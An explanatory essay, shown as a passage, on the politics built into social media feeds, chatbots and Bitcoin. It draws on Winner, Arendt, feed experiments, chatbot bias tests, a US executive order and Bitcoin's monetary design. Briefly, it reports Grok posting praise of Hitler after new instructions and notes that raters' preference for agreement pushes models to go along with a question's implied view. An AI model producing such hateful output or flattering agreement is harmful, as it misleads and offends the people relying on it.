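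Longo and Coeckelbergh draw on the political theorist Hannah Arendt to explain why durability matters to politics. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she compared the world of made things to a table, which brings the people sitting around it together and also keeps them apart. Things outlast conversations, so people who disagree can return to the same object and keep arguing about it. On this view, Moses's bridges could sort travellers consistently only because they stayed in place, which also let people argue later about what the bridges were for.

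A feed, unlike a table, is not a stable object that people can share. TikTok's For You page, one of Longo and Coeckelbergh's examples, changes according to what each viewer watches, so viewers help make the feed that shapes what they see next. It is never finished, and no two people can look at the same one. Longo and Coeckelbergh conclude that users of such platforms share an "indeterminate, processual in-between," a process of constant adjustment, where people once shared a stable thing.

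People have difficulty challenging a personalised feed together because each of them sees a different version. Residents who dislike a park bench can meet beside it, but someone who suspects a feed of hiding a candidate's posts has no shared object to show a neighbour, whose own feed may be full of those posts.

Longo and Coeckelbergh admit that platforms keep some stable features, such as their moderation policies. They claim that the instability matters more politically, but offer no evidence for comparing the two.

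### What stays the same

A drawbridge can have politics even though it moves several times a day, and to understand them we would ask who operates it and for whom they lower it. We can ask the same about a feed, because the posts change much faster than the goal of the ranking or the company that sets it. Large platforms rank posts mainly by how likely people are to click, watch or comment, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

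An owner can change this goal too, as Facebook's has done several times. Around the start of November 2020, its parent company (now called Meta) made 63 emergency changes to the feed to reduce untrustworthy news about the presidential election. According to University College Dublin, they cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, but the company had reversed them by March 2021. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes another update in 2021 that explicitly reduced the visibility of political and civic news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports the resulting decline. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring back political content.

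The same company made all of these decisions, and neither users nor news publishers had a vote. In Winner's sense of politics, that is a fairly stable arrangement of authority. McCormick scrapped his molding machines but kept control of the foundry. A platform's owner can likewise drop a ranking rule and keep the power to choose the next one.

### Looking inside the code

Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that the many critics who want companies to publish their algorithms' code are looking for politics in the wrong place. They call expecting to find an algorithm's politics in its code a "category mistake", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. The code shows how the system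 works, but in Longo and Kudina's view the system's political meaning arises when people interpret the results, argue about them and act on them. Uber drivers, for example, have learned to exploit the company's changing prices without ever seeing the program that sets them.

Their main example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. Some users feel flattered at first, then notice that the portrait is generic and post it online, where others compare it with their own. One commenter wrote that they had received the same description, so perhaps all the users were the same person. Posting the portraits turns a private exchange into a public discussion of how the system describes people.

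*Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (Crawford, 2016) also looks beyond the calculation. The title refers to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy depends on open struggle between adversaries with real alternatives, and that any consensus leaves somebody out. Ranking algorithms usually hide such struggles by displaying only the winner. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit tried to identify the bombers from photographs. Their votes pushed to the top a theory about a missing student who had nothing to do with the attack, and news media repeated his name. Many users had objected, but a reader who saw only the ranking would have thought that Reddit's users agreed.

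Crawford suggested that sites such as Facebook and YouTube could copy Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of each page's earlier versions and of the arguments about them. A public record of changes to a feed's ranking rules would also partly meet Arendt's concern, because it would give people something stable to argue about even if their feeds never matched.

Longo and Kudina are right that published code would mean little to most people, and that people can judge a system without it. But users can only interpret what they notice. In the experiment on X described below, 74.2 per cent of participants, including those in the control groups, said they noticed no effect on their experience, and the others guessed changes that the researchers had not made. Yet the altered feeds changed how people felt about their political opponents.

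### Experiments on feeds

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. The researchers had expected this to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw considerably different content. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that content from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6 per cent of a Facebook feed, rose by 68.8 per cent, while uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. But after three months the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

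The experiment ran from late September to late December 2020, and Facebook made its emergency changes in the middle of it. For about half the period, the control group was using an unusually cautious version of the algorithm. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking than readers might suppose, and it illustrates how hard it is to test a system that its owner can alter during the test.

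Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran an experiment that did not depend on the platform, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and, in a later version, in *Science* (2025). They gave 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) a browser extension that rearranged the feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down some people's feeds and added them to others' for a week. The control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

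Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American opinion. The estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees.

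For about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

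| Share of users at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made opinions on these questions more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

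Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. Their posts then appeared in the chronological feed too, so turning the algorithm off did not remove them. The 2020 study may have found no effect on attitudes because it only switched the algorithm off, and did so for people who had already used it for years.

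The lists of followed accounts also show how a system that keeps changing can have lasting effects. California's tomato growers moved to flat land and changed their planting to suit the harvester, and would have stayed there even if its manufacturer had redesigned it. Users of X similarly changed their sources of news, although they can reverse that change by unfollowing accounts, which is much easier than moving a farm.

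The finding has limits. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and might react differently to the same posts. The results describe X in one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

### Effects without a known intention

None of these experiments shows what anyone at a platform intended. An earlier study had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. So although Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment more than six months after he took over, the conservative bias they found need not have come from an order by him. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so an algorithm built only to find popular posts might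 have favoured conservative activists without anyone wanting it to. We would need internal messages or instructions, like McCormick's letter about molding machines, to establish intention.

The first claim does not depend on intention. This case has a workable alternative, since the chronological feed was available on the same site, and some groups gained from the algorithm while others lost. Political activists accounted for 27.3 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5 per cent in the chronological feed. News organisations accounted for 11.3 per cent and 26.7 per cent respectively. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

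For six months around the 2024 election, Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 people either the normal rankings of Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Users reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

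These benefits are small, but the experiment is also evidence about the second claim. People other than the owners ranked the feeds for half a year, which suggests that feeds don't require their owners to control the ranking. The ranking was only partly independent, because the extension mostly rearranged posts that the platforms had already chosen, and it did not work on their phone apps. Still, the experiment suggests that a platform could let users choose who ranks the posts they see.

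### How chatbots acquire political answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, so its answer to a question about rent control starts from how people have written about the subject, and people who wrote more have more influence on it.

In a second stage, people compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. A rater who finds one side's arguments more reasonable can introduce a slant without intending to.

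The developers also write rules for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be even-handed, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Companies usually also give the model shorter instructions at the start of each conversation, which staff can rewrite in minutes.

Musk's company xAI has done this repeatedly with its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025, as *The New York Times* later reported, a user asked Grok what most threatened Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low fertility rates. Musk had announced his intention, which he did not do with X's feed. That same week, Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI blamed newly added instructions, including one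 telling it not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. Reading those instructions helped explain the chatbot's behaviour, which weakens Longo and Kudina's case against looking inside.

### Williams on language models

Williams applies Winner's thesis mainly to training data. He argues that language models generate whatever people are statistically most likely to accept, whether or not it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that is indifferent to the truth "bullshit". What counts as acceptable depends partly on the text developers train on. One cheap source was more than 600,000 emails from 158 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The emails included slurs against Muslims and exchanges in which people rated pictures of women. Earlier programs that mapped associations between words placed "woman" near "nurse" and "secretary"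 but far from "president". Williams insists that companies could build such systems differently, so his argument belongs under the first claim.

The weakest step in Williams's argument concerns Facebook. He traces the company to Facemash, a site on which Harvard students rated women's looks, and argues that the values behind that site are "baked into" Facebook's later systems. He therefore finds it unsurprising that social media harms girls' mental health. But the resemblance between Facemash and the later harm does not show that one caused the other. A site that began by exchanging recipes might do the same harm if it ranked photographs by how much attention they attracted. Facebook has also changed its ranking many times. To show a causal link, Williams would have to identify a feature that survived all those changes and show how it affects users now.

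The argument from origins works better for language models, because old text reaches new models directly through training. Later stages can still override that text's influence. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense, whereas Williams attributes the pictures to a user who asked for racially diverse Nazis. Historical photographs of German soldiers would have pushed the model away from such images.

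### Measuring slant

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for people, and early studies often did so. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that this is unreliable. Models gave different answers when the researchers paraphrased a statement or let them reply freely instead of making them choose between "agree" and "disagree".

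The way models work explains much of this. A question about "gun safety" resembles different writing from one about "gun rights", so a model is likely to continue it differently. Raters also tend to reward agreement, which encourages models to go along with the view a question implies. A forced choice rules out a chatbot's usual answer, often a list of arguments on both sides. The answer to a single question therefore depends on the question's wording as well as on the model.

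Researchers now test models with many wordings and more realistic tasks. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) used about 2.5 million requests for writing help on 212 political issues. The ten models it tested had similar leanings, and on a subset of American issues they were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters.

Another method is to ask readers. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, some 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant. The study measures how Americans perceive an answer, which may differ from whether it is fair.

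Developers have published their own tests for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI reported on a test of about 500 questions covering 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its GPT-5 models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but did worse on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias. That estimate includes answers on non-political subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets, so it is a poor guide to how often political answers are biased.

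A month later Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful.

| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
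| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested for qualities that they defined themselves and train their models to have. Equal treatment of two sides is a reasonable standard for a debate about tax rates, but a poor one when one side has its facts wrong. A model that argued equally well for and against a link between vaccines and autism would score highly while misleading half its readers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in these tests, so the scores are out of date. The definitions of fairness may last longer if developers keep using them to train and test new models.

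### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers to favour what the order calls dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example. The order cites a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. A company that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its model. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into their contracts.

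The order treats a chatbot's behaviour as political in much the way Winner's first claim does. It assumes that developers could have built their models differently and that their choice favours one side. But it tells developers not to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. That clause fits a rule somebody wrote, as with Gemini, better than an unintended slant, such as one from training data or from raters who all found the same answer reasonable. The order also permits partisan judgments that the user asked for or can easily find out about, so a company could satisfy that clause by disclosing a slant instead of removing it.

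The two principles may also conflict. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained programs that score answers, like those used in the rating stage, to prefer true statements to false ones. The training statements were meant to be factual and not political, yet the programs scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The reason is unclear. The selection of statements may have been slanted, or the programs may have picked up on style. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains a model to be truthful may still have to adjust it to make it look neutral, and someone must then decide how much accuracy to risk.

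For federal purchases, the order gives much of that decision to the government. It does not tell companies what to sell to anyone else, though a company might prefer to maintain one version of its model for all its customers. A later president could replace the order with a different idea of neutrality, and a developer could begin to comply by editing a few paragraphs of instructions. When a system is this easy to change, a bad choice is easier to correct, but whoever is in power can also demand a new one more easily.

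## Which political choices are built into Bitcoin?

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in January 2009, is much harder to alter than a chatbot, because its users run their own copies of the software and nobody can make them install a new version. Its basic rules about money have stayed the same since its inventor, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote them. In this respect it resembles Winner's bridges and machines more than a social media feed does.

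### How a payment works

Suppose Ana wants to pay Ben one coin. Her wallet program holds a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key that others can see. She writes a message assigning the coin to Ben's address, a string of characters derived from his key, and signs it with her private key. Anyone can check the signature with her public key, but forging it requires her private key.

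The signature doesn't stop Ana from signing the same coin over to someone else a minute later. A bank prevents this by keeping one set of accounts. Bitcoin has no bank, so its users have to agree on which payment came first.

Ana's program sends her message to other computers on the network, called nodes, each of which checks the payment against the record of earlier ones. If the signature is valid and she hasn't already spent the coin, they pass the message on. Other participants, called miners, gather valid payments into a batch called a block. Each block includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the previous block that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. This links the blocks in a chain, so altering an old block invalidates every block after it.

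Miners compete through proof of work to add the next block. A miner puts an arbitrary number into the block, computes the block's fingerprint and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner keeps trying other numbers, making an astronomical number of attempts. Checking a winning number takes a single computation. The software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. The winner receives newly created coins and the fees attached to the payments. Nodes reject any block that breaks the rules, so a miner who claims too many coins earns nothing for the electricity used.

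If two miners win at almost the same time, nodes follow whichever chain ends up with more work, normally the longer one. To take back her coin after six blocks, Ana would have to redo all that work and overtake everyone else. If a cheat controls a share q of the computing power, where q is less than half, and starts z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (q/(1 − q))ᶻ. With a tenth of the power and six blocks to make up, that is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 530,000. With 40 per cent of the power it rises to about 9 per cent, and with more than half the cheat is certain to succeed eventually. The security of the record therefore depends on how widely mining power is dispersed.

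### Money without an issuer

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, decide how freely to create dollars, and they pursue goals that Congress set. Bitcoin has no such officials, and its software creates new coins on a fixed schedule. *The invisible politics of Bitcoin* (De Filippi and Loveluck, 2016) traces this choice largely to the 2008 financial crisis, which Nakamoto took as evidence that people could no longer trust governments and central banks with the value of money.

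When a government covers its deficits by creating money, as Argentina's has repeatedly done, its people gain from a currency it can't issue. The government loses a source of income, which goes to miners instead, though competition makes them spend much of it on machines and electricity.

Voters also lose influence over the money supply. They can elect a parliament that changes the central bank's goals, but no election can change Bitcoin's issuance schedule. A holder who dislikes the schedule can sell, or try to persuade other users to adopt new rules. Husain (2020) proposed in *(De)coding a technopolity* that decentralising technologies can "depoliticize a citizen" just as much as centralising governments can, and Bitcoin's money supply is a good example.

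Bitcoin also has no company that can refuse to process a payment. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin the following year. Silk Road, an online market mostly for illegal drugs, opened in 2011 and relied on the same feature.

### No refunds and no names

A cardholder who never receives the goods can dispute the payment, and the bank can take the money back from the shop. With Bitcoin, only the recipient can return a coin, by making a new payment. Nakamoto wanted payments to be irreversible, and complained in the 2008 paper proposing Bitcoin that reversible payments force merchants to be wary of their customers and ask them for more information than they would otherwise need.

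The rule that payments cannot be reversed favours sellers over buyers, even when the seller is the dishonest one. It also favours thieves, because a payment signed with a stolen key looks exactly like one signed by the owner. When the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, 774,000 coins were missing, according to De Filippi and Loveluck, and no one could cancel the transfers. In *The Politics of Bitcoin*, Golumbia (2016) objected that card refunds and deposit insurance exist to protect people's property, so it is odd to give them up in the name of civil liberty.

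Buyers can get some of this protection back by paying into an address that releases the coins only if two of three people sign: the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. But they have to arrange this themselves, and the seller can refuse, whereas a cardholder has the right to dispute a payment without asking the shop.

Bitcoin also reverses the usual arrangement of privacy, in which a bank knows its customers' names and hides their payments from everyone else. Every Bitcoin payment is public, but users don't have to give their names. People without identity papers can therefore use it, which many banks would not allow. But once somebody connects an address to a person, perhaps through an exchange that asked for a passport, years of payments may be traceable to that person. American investigators used the public record to trace coins stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. De Filippi and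 Loveluck conclude that Bitcoin is "neither anonymous nor privacy-friendly".

The lack of names also rules out deciding on the next block by giving each person one vote, because anyone could invent a thousand pseudonyms. Nodes count computation instead, which costs money. An open ledger that doesn't check whether its participants are distinct people has to distribute influence according to something scarce, which can usually be bought. This requirement is the closest Bitcoin's design comes to Winner's second claim.

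### The cap of 21 million

The reward for a block started at 50 coins and halves every 210,000 blocks, which takes about four years.

| Period | Coins per block | New coins | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | 50 | 10,500,000 | 10,500,000 |
| 2012–2016 | 25 | 5,250,000 | 15,750,000 |
| 2016–2020 | 12.5 | 2,625,000 | 18,375,000 |
| 2020–2024 | 6.25 | 1,312,500 | 19,687,500 |
| 2024 to about 2028 | 3.125 | 656,250 | 20,343,750 |

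Each period adds half as many coins as the one before, so the total approaches

210,000 × 50 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 210,000 × 50 × 2 = 21,000,000.

Rounding makes the true figure slightly lower. The total hardly matters, because each coin divides into a hundred million parts. The schedule for issuing coins matters much more. Half of all the coins that will ever exist had been issued by the end of 2012, when, Golumbia notes, one cost about $13. The schedule gave most of the money to a few early enthusiasts, and anyone who joins now has to buy it from them or their successors.

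Savers have the clearest reason to like the cap. Somebody with 21 coins will always own at least a millionth of the supply, and no official can dilute that share. Advocates contrast this with the dollar, which by a common estimate lost over 95 per cent of its purchasing power between 1913 and 2009. Golumbia calls the comparison deceptive because wages rose too. Work that paid $1 in 1913 would have paid around $21.67 in 2009, enough to buy about the same amount. He is right about workers and about savers whose bank paid them enough interest, but the advocates' complaint is fair for anyone who kept their savings in banknotes.

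Debtors have reason to dislike a currency whose value rises. Suppose a carpenter borrows 100 coins when a chair sells for one coin, so she must sell 100 chairs to repay the loan. If prices then fall by a fifth, she must sell 125, and the lender gains what she loses. If prices rise by a quarter instead, she needs to sell only 80. When both sides expect prices to fall, they can agree on a lower interest rate, but a lender won't accept a rate far below zero when he could keep his coins. Central banks usually aim for slowly rising prices, partly to avoid this problem.

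Golumbia worries most that producers may earn more by holding on to money than by making things. Andreas Antonopoulos, whose handbook *Mastering Bitcoin* Golumbia criticises, had argued that shops could overcome hoarding with discounts, and mentioned 30 per cent. Golumbia replied that a business can't treat losses of that size as a normal cost.

The sharpest dispute is about financial crises. Banks lend out most of what people deposit, so even a sound bank fails if all its depositors demand their money at once. A central bank can create money, lend it to the bank, taking the bank's good loans as collateral, and withdraw it when the panic is over. Nobody can create extra bitcoin, so a bank that owed its customers bitcoin would have to borrow from existing holders, who would probably be frightened too.

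Supporters of the cap consider this a merit, because banks that expect a rescue take bigger risks at the public's expense. Nakamoto included in Bitcoin's first block a headline from *The Times* of 3 January 2009 about a second bailout for banks. The headline suggests a motive but doesn't establish one, because it also proved that the block was no older than that day. Both sides can cite historical evidence. In the 1930s, countries that left the gold standard early generally recovered sooner, but governments have also ruined their currencies by creating too much money.

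Because bitcoin's supply is fixed, any change in demand changes its price. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can adjust the supply of dollars when demand changes. Bloomberg's *Trump Team’s Bitcoin Reserve Strategy Takes a Market Beating* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell to $60,033, less than half its October 2025 peak. The cap protects savers from officials who might issue too much money, but those who buy at the wrong time can still lose money.

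### Right-wing software?

Winner described the outlook of many Bitcoin supporters before Bitcoin existed. In a 1997 essay on what he called cyberlibertarianism, he criticised people who combined enthusiasm for digital life with right-wing libertarian ideas about freedom and markets. His main example was a 1994 manifesto, the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", which said that the people, not the government, own cyberspace. Fernhout (2010), in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, reproduces the passage in which Winner finds that "the people" meant private owners, chiefly large communications firms. The manifesto even opposed making cable and telephone companies compete. Winner objected that such writers showed little concern for who would gain, who would lose and "who gets to decide".

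Bitcoin only partly fits this description. No firm owns it, and anyone may read its code. But its advocates, too, often equated escaping the government with escaping power. Golumbia cites an estimate that about 927 people owned half of all bitcoin in December 2013. Estimates based on addresses are rough, because one address may belong to an exchange that holds coins for thousands of customers, but given the early schedule, we would expect ownership to be highly concentrated.

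Golumbia built on Winner's essay but made a much stronger claim. He argued that Bitcoin puts right-wing extremism into practice as software. In the 1960s the John Birch Society, an American far-right group, taught that the Federal Reserve steals from the public by inflating the currency. Golumbia found the same idea in Bitcoin handbooks, newspaper articles and online comments, often from people who seemed not to know where it came from. He thought some of Bitcoin's features, such as its limited supply, fit conspiracy theorists' ideas well, though he did not claim that conspiracy theorists had designed it.

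Most of his evidence concerns what people said about Bitcoin. For instance, he quotes five of the 62 comments on a news story about a Senate hearing. These quotations show that the ideas circulated, but not how common they were, let alone what the software does. Dislike of inflation is also much older and more widespread than the John Birch Society. The carpenter's debt grows in real terms when prices fall, regardless of what influenced the person who chose the cap.

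The argument is stronger if we limit it to the cap, because the cap had a workable alternative, as Winner's first claim requires. Freicoin, a currency launched in 2012 with code adapted from Bitcoin's, took back almost 5 per cent of every holding each year to discourage hoarding. Few people used it, but it worked. Nakamoto therefore had a real choice, and the decision to reward holders favoured savers over borrowers. But Freicoin also counts against Golumbia's wider claim that blockchains in general embody right-wing politics, since a blockchain can enforce the opposite monetary rule just as strictly. A reviewer of his book for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead asked whether Bitcoin might make exchange cheaper, which people of any party could want.

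De Filippi and Loveluck argue more narrowly that Bitcoin embodies "a profoundly market-driven approach to social coordination", a claim that is easier to check against the code. The protocol is designed for self-interested strangers, takes no account of who they are, and pays them to cooperate. Loyalty and reputation have no role in deciding which block comes next. This describes mining accurately, but it is less accurate for the people around the ledger, who trust particular programmers to maintain the software and particular exchanges to keep their coins. De Filippi and Loveluck observe that Bitcoin also appealed to the left, as a way to undermine alliances between big banks and governments.

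Husain, Franklin and Roep (2020), in *The political imaginaries of blockchain projects*, sorted projects by the society their designers hoped to create. They found four groups:

- Crypto-libertarians want markets to replace the state, and include Bitcoin and most other currencies.
- Crypto-commonists also want to do without the state, but favour shared ownership. Members of the FairCoin co-operative, for example, make decisions in monthly assemblies.
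- Crypto-governmentalists use ledgers to make the state more efficient, as in Estonia's digital public services.
- Crypto-collaborativists bring together cities, citizens and public institutions.

Husain developed the groups from three years among blockchain developers, including a year of monthly meetings in Amsterdam and 25 informal conversations. Husain and colleagues had no fixed criteria for sorting projects, so another researcher might have grouped them differently. Their typology is better evidence of what designers hoped for than of what the systems do, and they warn that an equal design does not guarantee equality in practice. Still, the variety among the groups makes it hard to argue that a shared ledger has one natural politics.

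### What users believe

*Political, economic, and governance attitudes of blockchain users* (Korpas, Frey and Tan, 2023) analysed 3,710 responses to an online survey that ran from September 2021 to March 2022. Only 14 per cent of respondents called themselves conservative or right-wing, and the rest split almost equally between "liberal or left-wing" and "neither". Asked about their own goal, 39 per cent chose social change or disrupting the industry, and 29 per cent chose making as much money as possible. More than three-quarters thought it was a bad idea for a central bank to run a cryptocurrency.

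Korpas and colleagues also scored respondents on questions about profit, fairness and regulation, and 71 per cent came out right of centre. However, the scale's zero point was not in the middle of the possible scores. The typical respondent scored close to the middle, so a different zero point would have divided respondents much more evenly. The result therefore seems to give only weak support to Golumbia's view that people absorb right-wing ideas about money without noticing.

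The respondents were volunteers, recruited in English through blockchain forums, news sites and conferences. They could claim a digital collectible that required an Ethereum address. Of those who named a blockchain, 61 per cent chose Ethereum, the second-largest, and 31 per cent chose Bitcoin. An earlier survey of 1,200 people by the news site CoinDesk, which Husain and colleagues cite, found that 52 per cent of them were on the right and 45 per cent on the left.

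Bitcoin and Ethereum users differed little. Bitcoin users were more likely to say that cryptocurrencies need no human governance, but also more likely to say that government regulation can do some good. Bitcoin's supply is capped and Ethereum's is not, so we might have expected a wider gap if the cap attracted people with distinct political views or taught them those views. However, many respondents used both, which would hide some of the difference.

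### Governments and funds as owners

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a Strategic Bitcoin Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) cited the fixed supply of 21 million coins and an advantage to being among the first nations to hold such a reserve. The government filled it with confiscated coins, including some from Silk Road's founder and from the Bitfinex hackers. BlockEden.xyz's *The Strategic Bitcoin Reserve at 90 Days* (2026) reported in May that the reserve held about 328,000 coins, worth about $25 billion, and that the government had not bought any. The Block's *What Is the U.S. Strategic Bitcoin Reserve?* gives estimates from roughly 200,000 to 328,000 and says no other state holds as many.

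The reserve rests on an order that a later president could withdraw. A bill scheduled for a vote in the House of Representatives in September 2026 would make it more durable. According to *What Is the Strategic Bitcoin Reserve Bill?* (Daodu, 2026), the bill would lock up about 198,000 coins for twenty years and require audits, but leave any purchases to separate legislation. A Senate bill published by Senator Lummis's office would store the coins in "a decentralized network" of secure facilities, all with one owner. In November, according to *US Treasury building Bitcoin custody framework for reserve* (Halvorsen, 2026), the Treasury was said to be preparing to keep some coins itself and entrust others to outside companies.

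BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, holds more than twice as many coins as the American government, according to BlockEden.xyz, mostly on behalf of people who buy shares in its bitcoin fund. These investors give their names to a broker, rely on a company to keep the keys, and can't send a coin to anyone. A court can freeze their shares. They still benefit from two of Nakamoto's four choices, the cap and the absence of an issuer, but the other two hardly affect them.

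The ledger's rules are the same for the Treasury as they were for the first enthusiasts, but different rules now matter to the people who own coins, much as the back stairs in Latour's building came to separate students from flat owners after the servants had left. A government that holds bitcoin becomes a saver and benefits from the cap on supply as any other saver does. It still can't create coins, so the limit on the state that Nakamoto designed remains in force. But that limit constrains a government very little while people pay their taxes in dollars.

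The cap's effects on debtors and banks also depend on how people use the currency. Few people earn wages or take out mortgages in bitcoin. El Salvador came closest to changing that in 2021, when it made bitcoin legal tender and required businesses to accept it, but most people there kept earning and borrowing in dollars, and the government dropped the requirement in 2025 to secure a loan from the International Monetary Fund. As long as debts are in dollars, the carpenter's problem remains hypothetical, and the Federal Reserve can rescue a bank no matter how much bitcoin the Treasury owns. A country that made bitcoin its only money would lose that power, even if its government had no cyberlibertarian aims.

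## Who decides when a ledger's users disagree?

Bitcoin's users have fought for years over rules such as how much data a block may hold, though nobody has come close to changing the cap on the number of coins. Many had hoped a shared program would make such fights unnecessary. They reasoned that nobody needs to be in charge if everyone's computer applies the same published rules, and they often summed this up as "code is law".

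The law professor Lawrence Lessig had popularised that phrase in 1999 as a warning. He argued that code regulates people's behaviour, as law, social norms and markets do. Somebody can break a law and answer for it in court later, but code can stop them from acting. De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, illustrate the difference with software that prevents people from copying films and music. Copyright law often allows copying for teaching or parody, but the software rarely distinguishes these uses from piracy, so it blocks them too. Lessig wanted citizens to ask who writes the code and which values it serves, because programmers were making rules that no parliament had debated. De Filippi and Hassan cite Winner's essay for much the same point.

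Some blockchain advocates turned the warning into an ideal. On Ethereum, which launched in 2015, anyone can store a program called a smart contract on the ledger, and every node runs it. Two people who bet on a football match can put their stakes into such a program, which pays the winner without a bookmaker or a judge. Under the strict version of "code is law", the two have agreed to whatever the program does, and nobody should overrule it.

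De Filippi and Loveluck distinguish governance by the infrastructure, which the protocol carries out automatically (by rejecting a forged payment, for example), from governance of the infrastructure, which is how people choose and change the protocol. Nakamoto worked out Bitcoin's automatic rules in detail but left no formal procedure for changing them. On leaving the project in 2011, Nakamoto handed control of the main program's code to a contributor, Gavin Andresen, who shared it with four others. Anyone could suggest a change, but only this group could put it into the official version, which is why De Filippi and Loveluck call Bitcoin's power structure "highly technocratic". Users could still decline to install that version.

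### Bitcoin's block size

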